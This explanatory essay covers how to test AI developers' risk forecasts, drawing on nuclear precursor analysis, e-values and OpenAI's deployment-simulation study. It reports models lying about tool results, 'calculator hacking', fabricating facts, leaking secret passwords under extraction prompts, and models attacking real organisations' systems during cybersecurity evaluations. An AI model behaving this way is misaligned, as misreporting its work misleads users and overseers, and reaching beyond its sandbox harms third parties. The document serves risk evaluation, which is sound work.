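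Many AI products run on the same few models, and a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on every product built on it. If the 100 forecasts of 1% fell into ten groups of ten, and all the products in a group failed together or not at all, the regulator would in effect have only ten forecasts to test. If the forecasts are right, the chance of four or more incidents would rise from 1.8% to 9.6%. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of noticing that the forecasts are too low would fall from 74% to 40%. The four cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models reached real systems may be linked in the same way. If one configuration error was behind all four, they are closer to one failure of isolation than to four.

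### Whether core melts contradict the calculations

Nuclear engineers have argued for decades about whether accidents contradict their forecasts. The forecasts come from *probabilistic risk assessment*. Analysts list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the figures. In his talk *Beware of the Assumptions*, Apostolakis (2014), then a commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguished this method from "global statistical analysis", which estimates how often accidents happen from past accidents at whole plants.

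Raju counted eight accidents that damaged the cores of commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The French company Areva had calculated about one per 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR reactor, and the American company Westinghouse about one per 2 million for its AP1000. Raju calculated that, given the record, there was about a 5 in 10^24 chance that the true frequency was as low as Areva's figure.

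That number depends on the accidents being independent, but three of the eight were at neighbouring Fukushima reactors hit by the same tsunami. Raju counts them separately because each reactor contributes its own years of operation. This makes sense for measuring a rate, but a test that assumes independence should count the three as one accident. When he does so, the probability is about 3 in 10^18, so Areva's figure fails the test under either count.

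A more serious problem is that the accidents happened at older reactors, while Areva's figure was for a new one. Raju responds with a second calculation in which safety improves as the industry gains experience, and the probability remains tiny. But he assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the early days, and Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the observed frequency, so his assumption nearly excludes Areva's claim before he looks at any accidents. He notes that readers can choose another limit, or none.

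The record is a fairer test of forecasts for the reactors that were actually running. The book chapter *General Conclusions* reports that calculations typically gave between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 accidents per reactor-year. If the true frequency was 1 in 10,000, the expected number of accidents in Raju's period is 1.5, and the chance of eight or more independent accidents is about 0.02%. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the total falls to six, and the chance of six or more is 0.5%. But *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That makes three accidents if Fukushima counts as one, and the chance of three or more is 20%. This count is compatible with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 but very hard to reconcile with 1 in 100,000, which would produce three or more accidents in only about one in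 2,000 such records.

The counts differ because people disagree about what qualifies. Raju includes the melting of 50 kilograms of fuel at the French plant of Saint-Laurent in 1969, and the chapter that gave the range of calculated frequencies counts 11 core melts. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive historical list, which surprised Raju, so *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) reconstructed one from the literature. It found that a random five-year period has a 14% chance of an accident at the top level of the international severity scale and a 67% chance of one at level 4 or above, but cautioned that "accident" is not clearly defined.

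The record is therefore good evidence that the lowest calculated frequencies for older reactors were wrong, and weaker evidence about any particular new design. It also casts doubt on the method, since a list of failure sequences tends to leave out the unforeseen ones. Like reactor companies, AI developers could respond to incidents that count against their forecasts by pointing out that those incidents involved older models. They could nearly always make this reply, because they release new models far more often than reactor companies introduce new designs.

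### Near misses

Three, six or eight accidents provide little data. The NRC gets more by analysing near misses, which it calls *precursors*. In 1978 a review committee advised it to make more use of operating data. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

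The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor core. Plant operators must report certain events, and analysts discard about 85% of the reports in a first screening. For the rest, they adjust a computer model of the plant to match what had failed and calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. If safety equipment was out of order but nothing had disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the outage raised the probability of core damage over the period it lasted. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the usual threshold for a precursor at one in a million, and for a "significant" precursor at one in a thousand.

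The highest value on its list of significant precursors is 40%, for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. An engineer started the fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California in 1978 has a value of 30%. Faulty readings indicated enough water in a steam generator that was drying out, so operators reacted late. Neither event damaged a core, but together they count as 0.7 of an accident. A relief valve that stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977 has a value of only 0.1%. Eighteen months later, a stuck-open relief valve was part of the accident at Three Mile Island.

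Analysts can add up these probabilities and divide by the years of operation to estimate how often cores will be damaged. The first precursor study did this for 1969 to 1979. Its team screened about 19,400 event reports and found 169 precursors, according to *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents*. The team estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The NRC named Three Mile Island, Rancho Seco and the Browns Ferry fire as major contributors to that estimate.

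The industry objected. Its safety body, INPO, reanalysed the important events and concluded that the estimate was thirty times too high, which would bring it down to between 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 18,000. The NRC (1983) noted that INPO had included years of operation up to 1982 but not the precursors from 1979 to 1982, which makes any frequency look lower. INPO had also given credit for the expected effect of repairs after Three Mile Island and other accidents. That credit is reasonable in an estimate of future risk, if the repairs work, but not in a test of an earlier forecast, because the forecast covered plants without the repairs. Similarly, if a developer patches its model after a near miss, a test of its earlier forecast should not give credit for the patch.

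For Arden, near misses could be more informative than the incident itself. Suppose its 1% comes from two estimates, 0.2 break-ins a year and a 5% chance that a break-in does $10 million of damage. In the first year, operators catch the model inside other companies' systems three times, and it does no damage. Three break-ins in a year are about 165 times as probable at a true rate of two a year as at 0.2 a year. For the incident, that ratio was only 10.

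Arden could accept that it had underestimated break-ins and still defend the 1%, by arguing that operators catch the model so reliably that only one break-in in 300 leads to damage. Three successful interventions are too few to show this, because operators who failed 5% of the time would still have an 86% chance of succeeding three times in a row. But Arden's published estimate of that failure rate was 5%, so if it now needs a much lower figure to keep the 1%, people can see that it changed its estimate after the event.

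The weight of a near miss always depends on such a figure, which nobody observes. The NRC calculates it with detailed models of every plant, and the precursor programme is partly meant to correct those models, for instance where they mishandle failures with a shared cause. Nothing equivalent exists for AI incidents. The NRC's analysts also look for failures that overlapped in time. If a backup generator fails its monthly test, they may find that it had been unable to work since the previous test, and that a second generator was out for maintenance on five of those days. Two failures that look minor in separate reports can be serious when they overlap, and the same would be true of a filter and a monitoring system being off on the same day.

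A simple count of near misses can mislead. American nuclear plants had 74 near misses, or precursors, in the decade to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The NRC found no statistically significant increase in any category and took this as a sign that its oversight remains effective. With so few events, the test could easily have missed a moderate rise. The NRC does acknowledge that precursors involving emergency generators have become more frequent, with 16 in three years, matching the programme's record.

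### Looking after every event

The tests of pooled forecasts assume that a regulator decides in advance how many forecasts to wait for, and then checks the results once. Most regulators will check whenever something happens, and repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a regulator receives a forecast of 1% each year and checks every year whether the incidents so far are too surprising at the usual 5% level, it will object after one incident in the first five years, or two in the first 35. Even if every forecast is right, the chance that it objects at some point in those 35 years is 8.3%, and it keeps rising after that.

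Statisticians have developed *e-values* for this situation. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains that the simplest e-value is the likelihood ratio. E-values from successive periods can be multiplied together. For Arden's forecast against the 10% alternative, the e-value is 10 after an incident and 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, after a quiet year. If the forecast is right, the average is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (0.90/0.99) = 1. If the true risk is below 1%, the average is below 1, so the same e-values can also be used to test a forecast of "at most 1%".

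*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) presents this as a betting game. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against Arden's forecast at odds that are fair if the forecast is right. Each incident multiplies the sceptic's money by 10, and each year without one multiplies it by 0.91. If the forecast is right, the sceptic can't expect to make a profit with any strategy for betting or quitting, so a large gain is evidence against the forecast.

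Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, implies that someone who makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of doubling the money, which has at most a 50% chance of ever happening. A regulator can thus reject the forecast at the 5% level as soon as the product of the e-values reaches 20, and the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5% however often the regulator checks. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that this holds for any stopping rule because the product can't become negative. The regulator may stop after 100 observations, on reaching 20, or on a boss's orders, an example from *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020).

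One incident raises the product to at most 10, so with these numbers it is never enough to reach 20. Two incidents are enough if there are no more than 16 years without an incident, and three are enough if there are no more than 41. The years can belong to different developers, as long as each forecast was 1%. If the true risk is 10%, the regulator will need more than 20 forecast-years on average to reach 20. If it is 5%, the regulator will need more than 120, partly because the sceptic is betting on a risk of 10%.

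The method is cautious. Over the first 18 forecasts, the real chance of a false alarm is 1.4%, below the guaranteed maximum of 5%, partly because the guarantee covers an unlimited future that the regulator may not need. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a lower threshold if the regulator commits to a final date. The regulator can still stop earlier, but it may lose the protection against false alarms if it continues past that date. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the ordinary threshold as "quite tight" in practice, although the total jumps unusually far in a test where a single event multiplies it by ten.

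The regulator has to choose the alternative before it sees the outcome, because after an incident it would always be tempted to claim it had bet on a higher figure. Had it bet on a true risk of 20%, one incident in the first year would have taken the product to 20, but each year without an incident would have multiplied it by 0.81. A regulator that can't decide could divide its starting money among several alternatives, since an average of e-values is also an e-value, as *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) points out. That paper applies the method to weather forecasts. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) uses e-values to test whether one forecaster of yes-or-no events outperforms another, so a regulator could also compare Arden's 1% with an outside evaluator's 5%.

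Averaging also helps when incidents share a cause. Multiplying e-values from the same year is invalid if several products can fail together. If ten products on one base model all have an incident on the same day, and each incident has an e-value of 10, multiplying gives ten billion, while averaging gives 10. E-values from successive years can be multiplied even if the years are not independent, provided that each forecast was right given everything that had happened by then.

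After a long period without incidents, the test needs more incidents to raise an alarm. After 25 years without one, the product is about 0.09, and two incidents raise it only to 9. This is fair if the risk has stayed the same, but a developer whose early models were safe could become careless while the product stays below 20 for some time. The regulator could start a new test with each generation of models, but each test would have its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

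The test limits how often correct forecasters face a false alarm, so rejection at the 5% level doesn't mean the forecast is 95% likely to be wrong. A product of exactly 20 raises the probability of an understatement to 51% for the regulator who started at 5%, and to 83% for the regulator who started at 20%. Whether 51% is enough for a formal finding against Arden depends on the standard of proof.

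## Forecasts of frequent failures compared with real use

A regulator may wait years for enough serious incidents to test a forecast like Arden's, but a popular model makes small mistakes every day. Some affect safety, such as inventing the result of a tool the model never ran. If a developer forecasts how often this will happen, people can check the forecast within weeks of release. In June 2026 OpenAI published a study that did this for several versions of GPT-5, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

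### Deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's method, which tests an unreleased model on past conversations. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then finalise the instructions for a grader, a language model that checks whether a reply shows a particular kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on the new model's replies in real use and compare the two rates.

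Fixing the grader in advance prevents the developer from redefining a failure once the results are in, but it doesn't make the grader accurate. If the grader misses half of all lies both before and after the release, the forecast and observed rates can match even though both are half the true rate. The researchers acknowledge that their graders may be imperfect. Some graders also need to read the model's written reasoning, which might be harder to follow in future models.

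Models rarely mistake real conversations for tests. This is an advantage because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, which would make the forecast too low. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations.

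The main forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of deception. The researchers also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

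The researchers preregistered three hypotheses. The first two were that the simulation would forecast failure rates more accurately than assuming that every rate stayed the same as under the previous model, GPT-5.2, and more accurately than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. They tested the first two with a proper scoring rule based on how probable each forecast had made the observed number of failures.

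### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7.

For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and real failure rates. This is less impressive than it looks, because using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecasts gives 0.87. The real rates range from below 1 to over 300 per 100,000 replies, and a failure that is common in one model is usually common in the next, so even the old rates correlate strongly with the new ones.

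The table shows three of the better forecasts, followed by all five that were wrong by more than a factor of two. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
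| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did not beat the assumption that rates stay the same. It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time. The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that success.

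In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation forecast a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate more than tripled. Chance can't explain an error this large, because in a sample of 700,000 replies the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would produce about 12 cases, and the real rate of 35.2 would produce about 246. All five of the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error if a developer is using them to decide on a release.

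The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every behaviour in the first group. Developers care most about large changes, but nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change that much.

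The comparison with Challenging Prompts is fairer, because large changes don't automatically count against that test. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates for 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047).

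The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour, and the audit of real conversations found none. This result assumes that the audit detects any misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The main evidence is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Calculator hacking was fairly common, however, so the audit might still miss a subtler behaviour.

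### Where the errors came from

A simulation can give the wrong failure rates because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test conditions differ from those of real use. After the release, the researchers separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in the rates had to come from the test conditions. To measure the effect of the conversations, they compared this replay with one that used GPT-5.2's conversations.

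The test conditions caused most of the largest errors. With perfect conditions, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, instead of the factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main problem was generating the simulated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the errors, and forecasts for later models will have to show whether the fix worked. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel each other out, so reducing one could make some forecasts worse.

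Rates also changed during a single model's deployment, and for a typical behaviour they varied more in that time than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The main comparison covered days 7 to 21 after GPT-5.4's release, and a forecast that was right for that period could be wrong six months later.

The study also left out much of the models' use. It covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise and conversations with attached files. It also excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the API, through which other companies build products on the models. The study applied the same filters before and after the release, so the comparison is fair for the remaining conversations. But a forecast like Arden's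 concerns agents working with other people's systems, and the study excluded most of that use.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to simulate coding agents, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. An unreleased agent could do damage if it replayed these sessions on live systems, so another model imitated the responses of the agent's tools. At first, a judge model comparing a real session with a simulated one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper gives forecasts made this way for GPT-5.5 but doesn't compare them with the model's later behaviour.

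### What changed after the release

The final comparison used GPT-5.4 forecasts made after the release instead of the researchers' pre-release forecasts. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, made the simulation more realistic after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The dates are slightly inconsistent, because the measurement period began on 12 March, seven days after release, which implies a release on 5 March, the day before the first forecasts were registered. Time zones may explain the difference.

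After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also found two mistakes in the comparison, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse than they should have been. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
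|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The researchers published all three versions and cautioned readers against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation of their hypothesis. Publishing them all makes the study more credible and shows how much seemingly reasonable changes can affect a result. A regulator checking a release decision should score the forecasts of 6 March, because the company had those when it made the decision. On those forecasts, neither comparison was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Updated forecasts are useful for judging whether the method is improving, but the company held the outcome data for weeks before registering those forecasts, so outsiders have to trust that nobody looked at the data first.

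### A version for outsiders

The simulation requires private conversations, which OpenAI can't simply hand to a regulator. The researchers therefore repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

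Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this test to five models and 19 behaviours. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 is compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. For six behaviours linked to work with tools, such as claiming to have finished a task, the average error was about 37 times larger than for the rest, though a few very large errors probably dominate that average. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, which makes them a poor substitute for long tasks.

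Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

A regulator with access to the model could use public conversations to question a developer's forecast before release. If the developer forecast 2 lies per 100,000 replies and the regulator's own test found 60, the gap would be too large to be the method's usual error for ordinary chat, and the developer would have to explain it. After release, though, the real rate would still come from the developer's own data.

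### From frequent failures to rare ones

A model that often misbehaves in small ways might also be more likely to do something very harmful. Sheahan and Carroll found some support for this when they used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations meant to provoke high-stakes misbehaviour, such as deception or resisting oversight. The two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way.

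They offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also affects serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as making things up. Either way, a ranking doesn't give the probability of a serious failure, since the safest model in the ranking could still be too dangerous to release.

Deployment simulation can't measure very rare failures directly. OpenAI puts its limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

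Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model will comply with a dangerous request. A model that refuses once may still have a small chance of complying if someone asks again. The researchers use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

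The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. To make the forecast, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts.

Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a 1 in 10,000 chance. These chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If this trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could forecast a serious weakness this way without seeing any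 harmful answers in the test.

The small risks from many prompts can also add up, so a large deployment can be likely to produce a harmful answer even if no single prompt is especially dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

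These tests drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source. In real use, attackers adapt to the model and customers find new uses for it, but the researchers tested neither change. Their simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests. The researchers suggest that the line could extend to billions of prompts, but nobody has checked it over the millionfold increase from a thousand prompts to a billion.

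Researchers can also make rare answers easier to observe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues steer a model towards harmful answers and then correct the estimate for the steering. This estimates the chance that a particular prompt will produce a harmful answer, but not how often people will send such prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that such direct estimates could supply the probabilities for the straight-line forecast.

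### Training models to fail predictably

The straight-line forecast can fail even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* identifies two conditions for an accurate forecast. The highest scores must continue along the line as prompts get rarer, and the test must include the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst results in use. The researchers tried the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models.

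One of their experiments shows how a small test can miss the worst prompts. They told a model to keep a password secret and collected prompts that tried to extract it, of which only 0.32% were of an especially effective kind. A random test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of this kind, while a deployment with 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the other prompts does not predict how effective these are.

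The researchers' solution is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small simulated test and a large simulated deployment, use the test to forecast the worst results in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the error. On passwords kept out of training, this cut the average squared error by a factor of about 60, equivalent to cutting the error itself by a factor of nearly 8. In a simple game where an agent must avoid traps, it cut the squared error by a factor of 14.

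A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one password experiment that did not guard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks adjustments that would directly raise a risk score. With this restriction, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

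A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. In an example the researchers chose for its large initial error, the forecast went from 1.8 orders of magnitude too low to within 0.3.

The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have, and the main experiments were artificial. Training also needs a large set of prompts that resembles real use, including its rare dangers, and developers can't deliberately include dangers they don't know about. The researchers also warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of one model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in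 none, but a regulator would need similar checks for every harm it cared about.

### Why this does not validate an estimate of catastrophe

Both methods forecast how a model will respond to a certain kind of input. Catastrophe also depends on what people do with the response and on whether other defences hold. For example, a model might give correct instructions for making a poison to someone who never tries to use them.

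Suppose Arden forecasts that its model will attempt two break-ins a year, and several years of monitoring confirm this rate. Arden also assumes that one attempt in ten succeeds and that 5% of successful break-ins do $10 million of damage, so it forecasts a 1% chance of such damage each year. If every attempt succeeded, the risk would be almost 10% a year at the same rate of attempts. Confirming that rate would remove one source of doubt about Arden's estimate, but it would not show whether the risk is closer to 1% or 10%.

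The GPT-5.4 results also show that forecasts can be accurate for most behaviours and still be badly wrong for another. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two, but the one for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. OpenAI discovered that error because it could count hundreds of cases. An equally large error in a forecast of catastrophe could go unnoticed until the catastrophe happened.

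How well Arden forecast its frequent failures should still affect how much a regulator trusts it, but bad results should usually count for more than good ones. Suppose a developer that correctly forecasts a 1% risk has a 90% chance of forecasting its frequent failures well, and a developer that forecasts 1% when the risk is really 10% has a 70% chance. These numbers are invented, but they reflect how much easier it is to count common mistakes than to estimate rare disasters. A regulator who initially saw a 20% chance that Arden had understated the risk would lower it only to 16% if Arden had forecast its frequent failures well, but would raise it to 43% if Arden had forecast them badly.

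## Incidents that refute a premise of the risk assessment

AI catastrophes are too rare for developers to estimate the risk from their frequency, so a developer who calls the risk low has to argue for it. The argument rests on premises, such as "the test environment is isolated" or "the filters run on all traffic". An incident that harms nobody can still show that one of these premises is false. How much this weakens the case for a low estimate depends on how much the estimate relied on that premise.

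### The chance that the argument is flawed

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) gave a formula for this problem in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about risks such as a disaster at a particle collider. When experts calculate a tiny probability, they assume that the argument behind it is sound. But the underlying theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a mistake in the arithmetic. The total risk therefore has two parts:

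total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 10% if it is flawed, and there is a 5% chance of a flaw. The total risk is 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.6%. Most of this comes from the possibility of a flaw, so even if a better calculation cut the 0.1% to zero, the total would still be 0.5%. If the chance of a flaw rises to 20%, the total rises to 2.1%, although the original calculation hasn't changed. An observation raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 20% if it is 4.75 times as probable when the argument is flawed as when it is sound.

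The American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 showed that a premise of its yield forecast was false. Physicists expected about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, an error that more careful work on the rest of the calculation wouldn't have corrected.

The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate, but a developer's record offers some guidance. If auditors checked forty premises from Arden's earlier assessments and found two false, 5% would be a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that any new premise is false. If an argument depends on eight such premises, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 34%.

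The risk if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the flaw. Some flaws make no difference, and some make the estimate too high. Once people know which premise is false, they should stop using a general figure like 10% and redo the calculation without that premise.

This is easy for Arden, whose 1% forecast assumed a 0.5% risk in a year with its safeguards on, a 20% risk in a year with a serious lapse, and a 2.5% chance of such a lapse. Suppose Arden discovers in December that its main filter was off for its largest customers all year, and that nothing happened. By Arden's own figures, the risk that year was 20%. Arden can remove the immediate danger by switching the filter on, but its 2.5% estimate of the chance of a lapse now looks too low. If Arden raises it to 15%, its forecast for the next year becomes 3.4%.

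### Naming the observations in advance

After a surprise, a developer can often reinterpret a premise so that it still holds. Engineers working on self-driving vehicles have a way to prevent this. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, a company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The company also chooses *safety performance indicators*. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who led the drafting of the standard, describes an indicator as a measurement attached to a particular claim in the safety case, with a threshold that shows the claim is false if the measurement crosses it.

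For example, a company might claim that its cars pass within a metre of a cyclist no more than once in 10,000 encounters. If its road data show one such pass in 2,000, the claim is false even if no car has hit anyone. The company then has to improve the cars or argue for their safety without using the claim. The claim would still be false if the average distance from cyclists had increased over the same period, because it is about close passes.

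An indicator only detects the kind of failure that someone thought to measure. A developer can partly make up for this by counting serious failures of kinds that its assessment didn't discuss. Arden could state in advance that it expects no more than one of these a year. A second in the same year would suggest that Arden's list of dangers was too short, whatever the two failures were.

### Anthropic's misalignment rating

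In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic is unusually explicit about its premises and supports its rating of the risk from misalignment with eight numbered claims. Zvi Mowshowitz explains how these claims fit together in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic divides the risk into harm from misalignment it already knows about, harm from unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations ("pervasive"), and harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.

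The company claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning that leaves no visible trace (Claim 1). It also claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low (Claim 2), that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely (Claim 3), and that expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low (Claim 4). It considers safeguards likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment (Claim 5) and somewhat likely to mitigate harm from pervasive misalignment (Claim 6). Finally, it claims that its list of threats is sufficient (Claim 7) and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low (Claim 8).

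According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. One discovery about covert capabilities could therefore undermine most of the argument.

Before the summer, Anthropic's risk rating was "very low". Anthropic mistakenly wrote "low" in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and corrected this to "very low" on 25 June. Five weeks later it disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. It raised the rating to "low" in the August report because of these incidents.

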